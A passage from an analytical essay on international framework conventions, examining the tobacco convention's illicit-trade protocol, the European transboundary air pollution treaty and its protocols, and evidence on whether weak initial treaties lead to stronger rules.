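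The dispute also shows a drawback of writing specific rules into a first treaty. The negotiators of 2003 wrote a definition that suited the products they knew. Governments could widen it by amendment or add a protocol on nicotine, but either would need far more agreement than they have now.

### Why states accepted specific duties

The negotiators could write specific measures into the convention because governments had already tried most of them. They knew a country could put a warning on a cigarette packet, whereas climate negotiators in 1992 had to guess how feasible it was to replace coal. Each state could also act alone, and most of the benefit went to its own people.

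In the ten-state example, acting costs a state 4.5 and brings it a benefit of only 1, so it waits for the others. If the benefit were 6, the state would act without a treaty, and no party would gain by leaving one. Tobacco control is closer to this second case, so the convention's wide membership is weak evidence about whether a hybrid convention can overcome free riding.

Burci argues that governments wanted a treaty because the main opponents of tobacco control were at home. A health minister who wants a smoking ban has to persuade a finance minister who collects tobacco tax and a trade minister who hears from exporters. An international duty strengthens the health minister's case for support and money, and the industry has a harder time lobbying away an agreed benchmark one country at a time.

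The text is vaguer where states needed something from one another. Tobacco-growing countries wanted guaranteed money to help farmers switch crops, but donors refused, and the parties agreed only to "promote, as appropriate" other ways of earning a living. The duty to stop cross-border advertisements depends on each party's "legal environment and technical means". Parties also had to "consider" a protocol on such advertising, but they have never adopted one.

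## A protocol on illicit tobacco trade

The tobacco convention has been in force for more than 21 years, and its parties have adopted only one protocol under it. The Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products deals with smuggled cigarettes, counterfeits and cigarettes that factories sell without paying tax. All of these undercut legal cigarettes on price, so they weaken the effect of tax increases, the measure that does most to reduce smoking.

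### The protocols that governments expected

In October 1999, delegates from 114 states met in Geneva to discuss what the convention should contain. WHO's *Convention-cadre de l’OMS pour la lutte antitabac* (1999), the report of that meeting, lists 14 subjects the delegates suggested for protocols. Several states wanted to start with subjects on which governments already agreed. Delegates also proposed judging each subject by its likely impact, its feasibility and the need for international action.

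| Subject | Main issue in 1999–2000 | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | How to control a trade that crosses borders | Protocol in 2012 |
| Advertising | Whether to ban it completely, given some constitutions | Article in the convention, then guidelines |
| Tax | Fear of smuggling, inflation and harm to the poor | Weak article, then guidelines |
| Product contents | Whether companies must prove new products safe | Article in the convention, then partial guidelines |
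| Industry liability | Whether to leave it to national law | Weak article, then non-binding decisions |
| Farming | How fast to end subsidies for growers | Duty to promote other livelihoods |

Smuggling did well on all three criteria. Joossens predicted in a 2000 review, *From public health to international law*, that a protocol on tax would be harder to agree than one on smuggling, because governments set taxes to suit their own economies. Smuggling also costs finance ministries revenue, which gave them an unusual reason to side with health ministries. No government openly defends smuggling, and even the big cigarette companies said they wanted to stop it. By contrast, WHO recorded in 2000 that some delegations wanted a clear statement on liability in the convention and several others wanted none.

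Cross-border advertising also needed international action, since a country acting alone cannot stop advertisements in foreign broadcasts. When the COP met in Bangkok in 2007, it had before it outlines of protocols on both illicit trade and advertising, according to *Comments and Recommendations on Draft Guidelines and Protocols for Tobacco Control* (2007), from Taiwan's Bureau of Health Promotion. WHO's *New guidelines adopted on smoke-free environments* (2007) reports that the 146 parties decided unanimously to negotiate a protocol on illicit trade. They gave advertising to a group that was drafting guidelines, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Nations Take Strong Action Against…*. The need for cooperation was evidently not enough to produce a protocol. An advertising ban would have brought in no revenue, and some governments still thought their constitutions ruled one out.

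### Adoption and membership

Negotiations on the Protocol began in February 2008. After the fourth session, in March 2010, the draft (WHO FCTC, 2010) still used brackets and notes to show which passages had consensus. Most delegates had a background in health, but much of the text dealt with customs and criminal law. The negotiators needed a fifth session in 2012, and the Conference of the Parties adopted the Protocol in Seoul that November.

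The negotiators left several of the hardest questions for later. Joossens had wanted to end duty-free tobacco sales. The Protocol does not ban them, but it requires parties to apply its controls to them and calls for research on how much they contribute to illicit trade. It also calls for research on whether governments could control the key materials that cigarette factories need, and it requires parties to "consider" banning online sales.

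The Protocol and the convention each needed 40 ratifications to enter into force. The convention entered into force 21 months after adoption, but the Protocol took almost six years, until 25 September 2018. One likely reason for the slower pace is that customs, police, finance and justice ministries all have to help carry out the Protocol, and many countries had to change their criminal law first.

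The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol To Eliminate Illicit Trade In Tobacco Products* lists 73 parties in 2026, including the EU, compared with 183 for the convention. Only 11 have joined the Protocol since the start of 2021, or about two a year. At that rate, it would take more than 50 years to reach 183.

China, which makes more than two-fifths of the world's cigarettes, signed the protocol in January 2013 but has not ratified it. South Korea, which hosted the adoption, and South Africa have not ratified it either. Russia, Japan, Ukraine, Belarus and the United Arab Emirates have not signed it. Belarusian factories have long supplied smugglers in Poland and the Baltic states, and traders have used free zones in the Emirates, where goods can pass through untaxed, to hide where cigarettes are going. The United States and Indonesia can't join because they are not parties to the convention.

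The membership is a little better than these absences suggest. Paraguay, for years the main source of contraband cigarettes in Brazil, joined in 2022. Eight EU countries have not joined individually, but the EU's tracking law covers them.

### Following a carton through the system

The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (2018), the British government's printing of the treaty, sets out the controls, starting with licensing. Each party must forbid anyone to make, import or export tobacco products, or the machines that make them, without a licence or an equivalent form of control. Applicants have to give details such as their bank accounts, the serial numbers of their machines and the market they intend to supply. Parties only have to "endeavour" to require licences for wholesalers, hauliers and shops.

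Companies must find out who their customers are, compare each buyer's orders with likely demand, and report any evidence that a buyer is breaking the rules. For example, a country with a million smokers who each smoke ten cigarettes a day consumes about 3.7 billion a year. If a wholesaler there orders 10 billion, most of them are probably going to other countries.

Each party must require a unique mark, such as a code or secure stamp, on every packet of cigarettes within five years of joining, and on other tobacco products within ten. The mark shows what the product is, where and when the factory made it and, if known, where it is meant to be sold. It also links to a record of the first buyer's invoice and payment, the shipping route and any known later buyers.

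The records stay in national or regional databases. A party can request another party's records through a "global information-sharing focal point" at the convention's secretariat, but only to detect or investigate illicit trade. The other party must not "unreasonably withhold" the information. Parties must also outlaw smuggling and the forging of marks, although each decides which of these acts to make crimes. Other articles cover joint investigations, legal assistance and extradition.

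Suppose a factory in Türkiye makes a carton of ten packs for sale in Iraq, and a wholesaler there sells it to a smuggler. Customs officers find it in a lorry in Hamburg. They scan a pack, see that it was meant for Iraq and send Türkiye a request through the focal point. The Turkish records show who paid for the carton and that its last recorded stop was the wholesaler's warehouse. Iraq can then investigate the wholesaler, and Türkiye can stop the factory from supplying it. If several seizures are traced to the same wholesaler, the factory will find it hard to claim that it knew nothing about the smuggling.

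Tracing a carton works only if every country on its route keeps records. If a carton disappeared in a free zone in Dubai, the trail might end there, because the United Arab Emirates has no duty under the Protocol to record what happens next. For a counterfeit pack, the system can show only that the mark is false.

### Codentify and the role of manufacturers

Tobacco companies had already built their own tracking system. In the 1990s, investigators and internal company documents linked several large manufacturers to the smuggling of their own brands. In 2004, Philip Morris International settled a dispute with the EU over smuggling by agreeing to pay $1.25 billion over 12 years and to track its products. Its three main rivals later made similar agreements. Philip Morris developed Codentify, a system that prints a 12-character code on each pack on the production line. It licensed Codentify to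 those rivals in 2010, and together they offered it to governments as a cheap way to meet the coming Protocol's requirements.

The companies had a practical case, since they run the production lines and hold the shipping data, so any system depends on them to some extent, and a printed code costs less than a paper stamp with security features. But they would be producing the evidence about their own conduct. A factory that controls the codes could make packs without recording them or use a code twice, and the government would have no independent count to compare with the company's.

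The negotiators largely accepted this objection. Under Article 8, each party must control its own system, and its duties "shall not be performed by or delegated to the tobacco industry". Officials may deal with the industry only as far as strictly necessary. But manufacturers still have to mark the packs and supply much of the data, and governments can make them pay for the system.

There is room for argument about who counts as the tobacco industry. In 2016, Philip Morris and its partners transferred Codentify to Inexto, whose staff included former Philip Morris employees. Inexto describes itself as independent, but many tobacco-control groups disagree. The EU's system has caused a similar dispute. Member states appoint the bodies that issue the codes, but manufacturers choose and pay the firms that store the data, subject to the European Commission's approval. This is much safer than letting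 manufacturers generate the codes, but a storage firm still has a commercial reason to please the company it is supposed to help monitor.

Suspicion of the companies is based on recent evidence as well as events in the 1990s. In 2025, Nigeria reported that its investigation of British American Tobacco's local business had found evidence of illicit trade and obstruction, and had led to a large fine.

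### Estimates of the illicit market

Nobody knows how large the illicit market is. EnviroNews Nigeria's *UN treaty talks conclude with calls for cooperation to tackle illicit tobacco* (2025) gives a common estimate of 11% of the world tobacco market, and says governments could recover $47.4 billion a year in tax. Such totals usually combine national studies of very uneven quality. Some researchers collect discarded packs, but these include packs that travellers bought legally abroad. Others ask smokers, who may not answer honestly. Cigarette companies have paid for many of the studies and used high figures to argue against tax increases. The revenue figure also depends on a guess about how many smokers would pay the full price instead of quitting.

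Joossens used trade statistics instead. Exporters recorded 1,009 billion cigarettes in 1997, but importers recorded only 661 billion. After allowing 45 billion for duty-free sales, he found that about 303 billion were missing, or 30% of exports and 5% to 6% of world sales. This method is sensitive to small errors, since correcting an export figure that was 3% too high would lower the estimate by a tenth. It also misses cigarettes made and sold illegally within one country, so a comparison with the 11% figure can't show whether illicit trade has grown.

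Kenya is often cited as a success. It introduced traceable tax stamps in 2013, and officials reported that the illicit share of the cigarette market fell from about 15% to 5% within a few years. Later industry estimates put the illicit share at more than a quarter. Even if the official figures are right, they show that tracking can work but not that the Protocol caused the fall, because Kenya joined it only in 2020.

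The EU has tracked cigarettes since 2019 and all tobacco products since May 2024. In surveys that Philip Morris commissions, the accounting firm KPMG estimated the illicit share of EU cigarette consumption at about 8% in 2019 and 9% in 2024. Philip Morris has an interest in a high figure, but the share has plausibly not fallen, because criminal groups now make many cigarettes in hidden factories inside the EU, and these never enter the tracking system.

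### Implementation by 2025

Parties have done much more to implement the protocol domestically than to cooperate with one another. The WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Global progress in implementation of the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade* (2025) covers the 46 parties that reported, out of the 69 required to do so.

| Measure | Share of the 46 parties |
|---|---|
| Require a licence to import cigarettes | 89% |
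| Require a licence to make cigarettes | 80% |
| Put marks on cigarette packs | 70% |
| Require companies to check their customers | 44% |
| Have shared enforcement information with other parties | 41% |
| Have worked with other parties on investigations | 33% |
| Have given or offered other parties legal assistance | 22% |

Of the 46 parties that reported, 32 (70%) have marks, and 29 of those use a unique code for each pack. Only 18 mark cigarettes for export, which are the most likely to leave a country untaxed, though some of the other parties may not export any. At least six of the 14 parties without marks had missed their five-year deadline, since at most eight of the 46 had joined late enough to have time left. The parties that did not report have probably done less.

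The global data exchange exists formally but does little in practice. The Protocol called for it within five years, and the secretariat launched an interim version on 26 September 2023, a day after the deadline. Officials type requests and replies by hand in an encrypted messaging system, and the German officers in the example might well have done better to telephone their Turkish counterparts. *Global information-sharing focal point* (Meeting of the Parties to the Protocol, 2024) accepts this system as meeting the legal obligation and makes any more advanced version dependent on need and money. By July 2025, parties were still naming the people who would run their accounts, and *Global information-sharing focal point* (WHO FCTC Secretariat, 2025) had no statistics on use to report.

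Sixty parties attended the Protocol's fourth meeting in Geneva in November 2025, and mostly commissioned further work. Under *Assistance and cooperation* (Meeting of the Parties to the Protocol, 2025), a new working group will study how parties can jointly investigate and prosecute smugglers. An earlier group had already worked on cooperation. GATC, a coalition of tobacco-control groups, notes that only 14 parties had reported joint arrangements for investigations in an earlier round. In 2025, 33% reported them, or 15 parties. A second working group will examine the key materials for making cigarettes.

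The parties also asked the secretariat to find out what seizure data other organisations already hold. *Information sharing in relation to seizures by individual Parties* (Meeting of the Parties to the Protocol, 2025) points out that the UN regularly reports on seizures of drugs and wildlife. Seven years after the Protocol entered into force, its parties had no comparable reports on tobacco seizures.

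### Late success or stalled method

This history partly supports the case for framework conventions. The convention contained general duties on smuggling, and its COP turned them into a treaty with deadlines, licences and criminal offences. The treaty's duties are more demanding than most of the convention's. The lack of some other protocols also matters little, because the negotiators put firm rules on packets and advertising in the convention itself in 2003.

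But tax, liability and cross-border advertising, the subjects that divided governments most in 1999, still have no protocol. Only weak articles and non-binding texts cover them. Governments have met regularly over two decades without agreeing on binding rules for any of them.

Even on illicit trade, parties have mostly taken the steps that pay for themselves. A country can collect more of its own tax by marking packs, but when it traces a carton for German customs, its officers spend their time protecting Germany's revenue. A transit state that joined would have to police businesses that profit from its free zones, and it loses very little by staying out. Parties can require marks on legal imports from any country, but smugglers avoid those checks.

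The Protocol therefore seems to have stalled rather than succeeded late. Governments agreed on the least contested subject, and they have cooperated least where one country has to take on a burden for another's benefit. Kenya and the EU have built tracking systems, so the technology is probably not the main obstacle. The Protocol would look much stronger if China or the United Arab Emirates joined, or if parties began to trace one another's seizures routinely.

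## Testing whether weak conventions build norms and knowledge

Supporters of framework conventions can answer a record like that of the illicit trade protocol by arguing that conventions are meant to do more than set binding rules. They expect a convention to change what governments know and what they think they ought to do, so that stronger rules become possible later. Abbott and colleagues bring together several versions of this argument, citing Bodansky on consensus about facts and about conduct, the political scientist Peter Haas on networks of experts, and Brunnée and Toope on the trust that comes from repeated dealings. Abbott and colleagues also expect a convention to mobilise campaigners and interest groups at home.

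If these effects are real, they should be visible, but other causes could produce the same signs.

| Claimed effect | What we would expect to see | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared facts | Governments that disputed the science start to use the same figures | Better research that would have persuaded them anyway |
| Shared standards of conduct | Governments take costly steps and feel they must justify falling short | Promises that were cheap, or steps already planned |
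| Expert networks | Governments with members of the network in their ministries act sooner than similar governments | Governments that mean to act appoint those experts |
| Stronger domestic advocates | Campaigners and officials gain staff, money and influence after their country joins | Strong campaigners persuaded the country to join, or outside donors paid |
| Trust | Parties accept closer checks and deeper duties | Relations improved for other reasons |

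Too few countries have stayed out of the climate and tobacco conventions to allow a good comparison between members and non-members. The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, which covers Europe and North America, is a better test. Many of its parties stayed out of particular protocols, and researchers have studied it for decades.

### The air convention's monitoring programme

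In 1968 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén argued that sulphur from British and central European industry was making Scandinavian rain acidic and harming fish. The polluting countries opposed firm limits and would accept only a loose treaty that required its parties to "endeavour to limit" air pollution. Thirty-two countries and the European Community signed it, partly because East and West were looking for subjects they could cooperate on.

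The convention's most developed part was a monitoring programme called EMEP. As Gehring explains in *International Environmental Regimes*, governments report their emissions, and a computer model combines these figures with data on the weather and on chemical reactions in the air. This produces a yearly table of how much of each country's pollution falls on each of the others. Before these tables, a British minister could deny that cleaner power stations at home would help a Norwegian lake. By about 1990, according to Gehring, nobody still seriously disputed the method, and negotiators could concentrate on what to do.

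Better research might have settled the question without a convention. *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* (Isaksen, 2018) dates a broad scientific consensus to studies from 1972 to 1977, before the convention existed. But agreeing that sulphur travels is different from agreeing on a figure for each country. The OECD had cut back a similar earlier programme, partly under pressure from the main polluters, so EMEP's place in a treaty those polluters had signed probably helped it survive. EMEP's figures still have gaps because governments supply their own emissions data and some have failed to report.

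### From equal percentages to critical loads

The parties have added eight protocols to the convention. The early protocols on pollution mostly required the same percentage cut from every country, while the later ones set different limits for different countries.

| Year | Subject | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Monitoring | Contribute to the cost of EMEP |
| 1985 | Sulphur | Cut 30% from the 1980 level by 1993 |
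| 1988 | Nitrogen oxides | Return to the 1987 level by the end of 1994 |
| 1991 | Volatile organic compounds | Cut 30% by 1999, with exceptions |
| 1994 | Sulphur | Meet a separate limit for each country |
| 1998 (two protocols) | Heavy metals and long-lasting toxic chemicals | Restrict or phase out listed substances and uses |
| 1999 | Sulphur, nitrogen oxides, volatile organic compounds and ammonia | Meet separate national limits for each |

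Negotiators based the 1994 limits on critical loads. A critical load is the most pollution that a lake, forest or other ecosystem can receive without significant harm, as far as scientists know. If a forest can tolerate 5 kilograms of sulphur per hectare a year but receives 25, the excess is 20 kilograms. The 1994 protocol aimed to cut such excesses by 60%, which would bring the forest down to 13 kilograms. Scientists at IIASA had built a model, RAINS, to calculate where in Europe cuts would achieve this most cheaply. The resulting promises were very unequal. For example, Germany promised to cut its emissions by 87% and Greece by 4% (Patt, *Transboundary Air Pollution*).

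Haas calls a network of this kind an epistemic community, meaning experts in different countries who share an understanding of a problem and advise governments on it. Diplomats would hardly have arrived at such figures without the scientists who mapped the critical loads and ran the models. The scientists had less influence over the total. Byrne (2015) reports in *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* that the targets left out the most sensitive 5% of ecosystems in each map square and that governments then weakened the overall goal, both to save money. Byrne also judges that the limits agreed in 2012 went little further than what countries would have done anyway.

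Haas's own evidence came largely from the Mediterranean. In a 1989 article, he argued that governments there took pollution more seriously once marine scientists had gained influence in their ministries. This would fit the view that networks of experts matter, but a government that already cared about pollution would also be more willing to listen to marine scientists.

### Public promises as pressure

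The political scientist Marc Levy argues that weak rules could still change behaviour by making governments' commitments public. *European acid rain* (Levy 1993) compares the convention to a tote board, the racecourse display that shows how the betting stands. Everyone can see what each government has promised, so those that have promised little stand out. *Acid Lessons?* (Wettestad 1996) quotes Levy as saying that the rules were useful in "magnifying pressure on recalcitrant states" and in helping environmental advocates within each country.

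The 1985 sulphur protocol grew out of voluntary pledges by several countries. They proposed a binding agreement at the first meeting of the parties in June 1983, and when that failed, they announced 30% cuts of their own. Ministers from this "30% Club" signed a joint declaration in Ottawa in March 1984, and several eastern European countries joined at a conference in Munich that June. In September the parties agreed to draft a protocol, and 21 countries signed it in July 1985.

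The same method failed for nitrogen oxides. Alongside the 1988 protocol, 12 countries declared they would cut these emissions by 30% by 1998, but only three did. Byrne suggests that governments made this promise mainly because environmental groups pressed them to, whereas governments had led the sulphur campaign. Cost is at least as good an explanation. Much of the sulphur came from a limited number of power stations and factories, while nitrogen oxides also came from millions of vehicles. Norway had pressed other countries on sulphur for years, but its own ministries argued at length over nitrogen once the measures became expensive.

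Britain was an obvious target for this pressure because it was a large polluter that refused to sign the 1985 protocol. Campaigners and official bodies there used the convention's reports against the government, with little success in the short term. In 1994 Britain agreed to cut its sulphur emissions by 80% by 2010, but its power companies were already replacing coal with gas to save money.

### Cuts that countries had already planned

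Together, the parties to the first sulphur protocol cut their emissions by about 48% between 1980 and 1993, and all of them met the 30% target, all but five by 1989. Britain, which did not join the protocol, cut its emissions by 37%. Wettestad studied four countries closely and found that the convention explained little of what they did. Britain's emissions fell because of industrial recession and weaker demand for energy, the Netherlands switched to its own natural gas, and Norway burned less heavy oil.

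Germany was the exception, because environmental rules caused most of its cuts, but these rules had domestic origins. The West German government had doubted the Scandinavian case until the public became alarmed about dying forests at home. In early 1983 it was preparing rules to cut sulphur dioxide by a third by 1995. In 1985 it signed a protocol that required a slightly smaller cut by 1993.

Statistical studies disagree about how much of the fall in emissions the sulphur protocol caused. Isaksen built a synthetic match for each country, much as Almer and Winkler did for Kyoto. She found that emissions were 23% below the match after five years if she counted from 1980, but the effect was small and statistically insignificant if she counted from 1987, the year the protocol entered into force. Isaksen thinks governments acted early because they expected limits on sulphur, which was the convention's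 main concern from the start. But she acknowledges that countries whose emissions were already falling may have been more willing to join. France, for example, was replacing oil-fired power stations with nuclear ones in those years, largely to reduce its dependence on imported oil.

In *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007) estimated the effect of the 1985 protocol at about 3% a year, or roughly 22% over eight years. The version they published in 2011 found no clear effect. Isaksen attributes that result mainly to the assumption that each country's emissions would have continued along their own trend. This assumption can hide cuts that governments made because they expected a protocol, but without it, cuts made for unrelated reasons can be wrongly attributed to the protocol.

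Isaksen's estimates for the later protocols are harder to dismiss, because she counted from the year before governments adopted each one. After ten years, nitrogen oxide emissions were 18% below the match, and emissions of volatile organic compounds were 20% below. But the European Community was tightening its own rules on cars and power stations at the same time, and it could take members to court. The convention probably had some effect on emissions, but the evidence does not show that it caused most of the fall. The claim in WRI's *The Most Successful Air Pollution Treaty You’ve Never Heard Of* that the convention prevented 600,000 premature deaths a year in Europe therefore looks too generous.

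### Trust between East and West

Brunnée and Toope think a new agreement should avoid confrontation so that states gain confidence in one another. Downs notes that they would even prefer the word "implementation" to "compliance". The air convention followed this approach for years. Its staff collected and published the parties' reports without judging them, and governments from both sides of the Cold War kept meeting through some of the conflict's tensest years.

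If these meetings had built lasting trust, the eastern countries should have taken on more duties over time. Instead, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine ratified none of the protocols adopted after 1990. Byrne partly attributes this to the end of the Cold War, which removed a diplomatic reason for taking part, and to a lack of financial help. Western European countries did accept deeper duties, but most of them were also bound by EU law, so the effect of trust built within the convention is hard to separate from that of EU membership.

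Closer checks seem to have improved reporting. The 1994 protocol created a committee to review compliance, and its remit later extended to the other protocols. The committee's only power was to name countries that fell short, yet the reporting rate under the nitrogen protocol rose from 82% in 1998 to 99% in 2003. The parties may have needed some trust to create the committee, but avoiding the subject of compliance had not improved reporting as much.

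### Emission inventories and climate laws

The UNFCCC requires countries to publish emission inventories, and it promised developing countries money to compile them. China and India submitted their first official inventories in 2004, using figures for 1994. That was slow, but many poorer countries would probably not have compiled an inventory at all without the requirement and the money.

Researchers can estimate emissions without official inventories. Isaksen used a global database built from statistics on fuel use and other activities, because the air convention's official data covered too few countries and years. But when a country has an official inventory, its government has accepted the figures as its own and its officials have learned how to produce them. The quality of inventories also depends on incentives, as Kyoto's bans on emissions trading by countries with faulty inventories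 showed.

The connection between the UNFCCC and climate laws is much less clear. Researchers at the London School of Economics counted about 60 climate laws and policies worldwide in 1997, five years after governments adopted the convention, and more than 1,200 in 2017. Fankhauser, Gennaioli and Collins found in 2016 that countries were more likely to pass climate laws when others already had. This pattern fits the idea of a shared standard, but governments can copy one another without a treaty. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, which became a model for several other countries, followed a domestic campaign led by Friends of the Earth.

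### Tobacco control units and campaigners

The tobacco convention does more than the UNFCCC to strengthen its supporters inside governments. Article 5.2 obliges each party to set up and finance a coordinating body or contact point for tobacco control. Most parties report having one, though fewer have a full unit with its own staff. Such an office can survive a change of minister and has a reason to keep asking for money and stronger laws.

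It is hard to tell how much influence these offices have gained from the treaty. A health ministry can satisfy the article by giving one official another title. Where the offices have grown, Bloomberg's money and WHO's practical help may have contributed as much as the legal duty.

The effect on campaigners is easier to trace. GATC began in 1999 as the Framework Convention Alliance, a coalition that groups formed to influence the treaty negotiations. It grew to include hundreds of organisations from more than 100 countries, many of which had not worked together before. Without the negotiations, the groups would have had little reason to form such a coalition then. But they formed it four years before governments adopted the convention, so the prospect of a treaty was enough to unite them. Strong campaigns can also develop where no treaty applies, as in the United States.

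### Prices, interests and stalled talks

Downs doubts that governments usually change their minds because of discussion. He argues that their preferences shift mainly when prices do, often because of new technology. The United States could lead on the Montreal Protocol because its chemical companies were developing substitutes for CFCs. European governments found it easier to ban oil-based fluids for drilling new oil and gas wells once water-based ones were available. Downs adds that news from a treaty's meetings also reaches non-members through the press and campaigners, so membership should make little difference to what a government knows. Talks can also go on for decades without changing anyone's position, as they have over Cyprus.

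The sulphur cuts in Britain and the Netherlands fit this explanation well. Murdoch, Sandler and Sargent (1997), in *A Tale of Two Collectives*, also found that a model of countries' demand for cleaner air explained sulphur cuts in 25 European countries fairly well, though it did less well for nitrogen. But treaties can affect prices. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, wound down its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as governments prepared to negotiate limits. Downs is also right that information spreads to non-members, but somebody has to produce it first, and governments had good reason to leave the cost of a monitoring network to others.

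Depledge raised a different doubt in *The Opposite of Learning*, arguing that the climate talks were ossifying. She thought negotiators had begun to do the reverse of learning and were repeating familiar positions, whereas most writers on environmental treaties assumed that governments learn from working together. For example, the second review of countries' duties never took place. Regular meetings also gave governments that wanted delay regular chances to block decisions.

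Climate science kept improving throughout this period, so better facts were not enough to advance the talks. Governments later overcame some of the paralysis that Depledge described in 2006 when they agreed in Paris to drop the old lists of countries. But in 2026 some governments refused to link the stocktake more closely to their future plans, which suggests that her diagnosis still applies to part of the talks.

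### Which effects need a binding treaty

The evidence that weak conventions build agreement on facts is the strongest, mainly because EMEP ended a dispute that had held up negotiations. There is good evidence that experts shaped the form of the air protocols, and moderate evidence that work on the tobacco convention strengthened campaigners. The evidence that conventions create shared standards of conduct is weaker, since governments kept their promises mainly where the cuts were affordable or already under way. The evidence that conventions build trust is the weakest, because détente or European law could also explain the clearest signs of it.

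Most of these effects can occur without a binding treaty. Two UN agencies set up the climate science panel in 1988, four years before the climate convention. The 30% Club relied on declarations, and the plan for EMEP goes back to a non-binding 1975 agreement between East and West. Governments have also used soft law to spread national plans on antimicrobial resistance and to create an evidence panel.

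A binding duty seems to help most in securing steady funding. The 1984 protocol made contributions to EMEP compulsory for the countries that joined it, whereas much of the convention's other work has depended on donors and a small UN budget. In the early 2000s the parties tried and failed to create a central fund for that work. Byrne reports that the plan for 2014–15 was still at least $1 million short.

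## Judging whether a weak start brings stronger rules or delay

Steady funding for monitoring is useful, but supporters of framework conventions also expect weak initial duties to lead to strict ones. Sceptics expect a weak treaty to take the place of a strict one. Both sides can cite treaties that seem to prove them right, because the usual evidence, such as high compliance or falling pollution, fits either view.

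### What a fair test requires

Compliance is easy to measure but is weak evidence of a treaty's effect. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states generally comply with their treaties, even with little enforcement, but argue that this is often because the treaties require little more than those states would have done anyway. The Kyoto Protocol later had full compliance, for example, but Russia could meet its limit without a climate policy. A better measure is depth, meaning how much a treaty requires states to change their behavior, but measuring it requires an estimate of what they would have done without the treaty.

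People often replace that counterfactual with something easier to observe. Some compare later conditions with those on the day of signing, which credits the treaty with every improvement, whatever caused it, and gives it no credit for slowing a problem that kept getting worse. Others compare conditions with the treaty's goal. Selin and Selin (2026), in *How to evaluate a global environmental agreement*, note that many environmental treaties provide for evaluations, partly to keep the parties on track towards their shared objectives. Such evaluations are useful for planning, but a treaty can achieve a lot and still fall far short of its goal, and the parties can reach a goal without the treaty's help.

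Weak and strict treaties are also hard to compare because governments don't choose between them at random. Suppose governments face 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones, and solve 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones whatever kind of treaty they write. If they write strict treaties for 80 of the easy problems and 20 of the hard ones, and weak treaties for the rest, they will solve 68 of the 100 problems with strict treaties and 32 of the 100 with weak ones. Strict treaties will look more than twice as effective, even though the kind of treaty made no difference.

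The bias can also be in the opposite direction. If governments insist on penalties mainly where the temptation to cheat is greatest, treaties with penalties will deal with harder problems and so look less effective than they are.

Comparing two rules for the same problem can reduce both biases. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell did this in 1994 for oil that tankers discharged at sea when they cleaned their tanks. Governments first limited how much oil a ship could discharge, and crews often ignored the limits because they were hard to catch. In the 1970s, under the MARPOL convention, governments also required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Inspectors could check this in port, and nearly all owners complied even though the tanks were expensive. Both rules involved the same industry and most of the same governments, so the design of the rules probably explains much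 of the difference in compliance. Few comparisons between weak and strong treaties are this well controlled.

### How long the first protocol took

The table gives the time from the adoption of five framework conventions to the adoption and entry into force of their first major protocols. It leaves out the air convention's 1984 protocol, which only funded monitoring.

| Convention | First major protocol | Years until adoption | Years until entry into force |
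|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution, November 1979 | Sulphur, July 1985 | 5.7 | 7.8 (September 1987) |
| Ozone (Vienna), March 1985 | Montreal, September 1987 | 2.5 | 3.8 (January 1989) |
| Climate (UNFCCC), May 1992 | Kyoto, December 1997 | 5.6 | 12.8 (February 2005) |
| Biodiversity, May 1992 | Cartagena, January 2000 | 7.7 | 11.3 (September 2003) |
| Tobacco, May 2003 | Illicit trade, November 2012 | 9.5 | 15.3 (September 2018) |

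The ozone treaties, the usual model for this method, were by far the fastest. The 2.5 years between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol slightly understates the time needed, because governments had already tried and failed to agree on CFC limits before they adopted the Convention. Elsewhere, ratification caused much of the delay. The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to be ratified widely enough to enter into force, longer than governments had taken to get from the UNFCCC to the Protocol.

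A short interval does not mean that the protocol dealt with the main problem. The Cartagena Protocol lets a country refuse imports of living genetically modified organisms, but does nothing to stop deforestation or overfishing, which are much bigger causes of species loss. The tobacco convention has the longest interval, but it needed a protocol less than the others because it already contained firm rules. Entry into force is also an imperfect marker. Ruth Greenspan Bell, in The Environmental Forum's *Getting to Results* (2014), points out that the nuclear test ban treaty has never entered into force, but the organisation set up to prepare for it runs a worldwide network of sensors that can detect very small explosions.

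Treaties that set specific duties from the start offer a rough comparison. Governments decided to negotiate a treaty on long-lasting toxic chemicals in February 1997, and the Stockholm Convention took effect in May 2004. They decided to negotiate one on mercury in February 2009, and the Minamata Convention took effect in August 2017. Governments therefore had binding rules on particular substances and products within seven to eight and a half years of deciding to negotiate. That is faster than every sequence in the table except ozone and perhaps sulphur. But these problems were narrower than climate change, and substitutes existed for many of the uses, so the comparison suffers from the selection effect described above.

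### Downs's fifty agreements

Downs tried to test the method with data in 1998, in response to a group of writers he called transformationalists, who include Brunnée and Toope. By his account, they recommend treaties that include nearly every state, begin with soft duties, require near unanimity for decisions and avoid coercion. Framework conventions come close to this description.

Downs and two colleagues read 50 environmental agreements in force that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration. Five used phrases too vague to classify, such as "appropriate action". The other ten provided for a specific sanction, fines, or enforcement in national law.

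They gave each agreement one score for enforcement and one for depth. The correlation between the two was 0.74, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Downs reads this as evidence that states won't accept demanding duties unless they can expect others to be held to them. He adds that penalties may matter even if they are rarely used, because a penalty that deters everyone never has to be imposed.

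A comparison within the 50 agreements bears more directly on weak starts. Fourteen had all the features transformationalists recommend. Seven others began with fewer states and much stronger enforcement, and admitted more members later. The median agreement among the seven was 53% deeper than the median among the 14, and the difference remained significant after the researchers allowed for the number of members. Nearly a third of the 14 seemed to have achieved nothing. Membership of the seven also grew by an average of 308%, enough to take a treaty from five members to about twenty.

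Downs concludes that small, strict agreements may be better at expanding than broad, weak ones are at deepening. He warns that the depth scale is crude and that readers should treat the data with "a healthy dose of skepticism". There are several reasons to take that advice:

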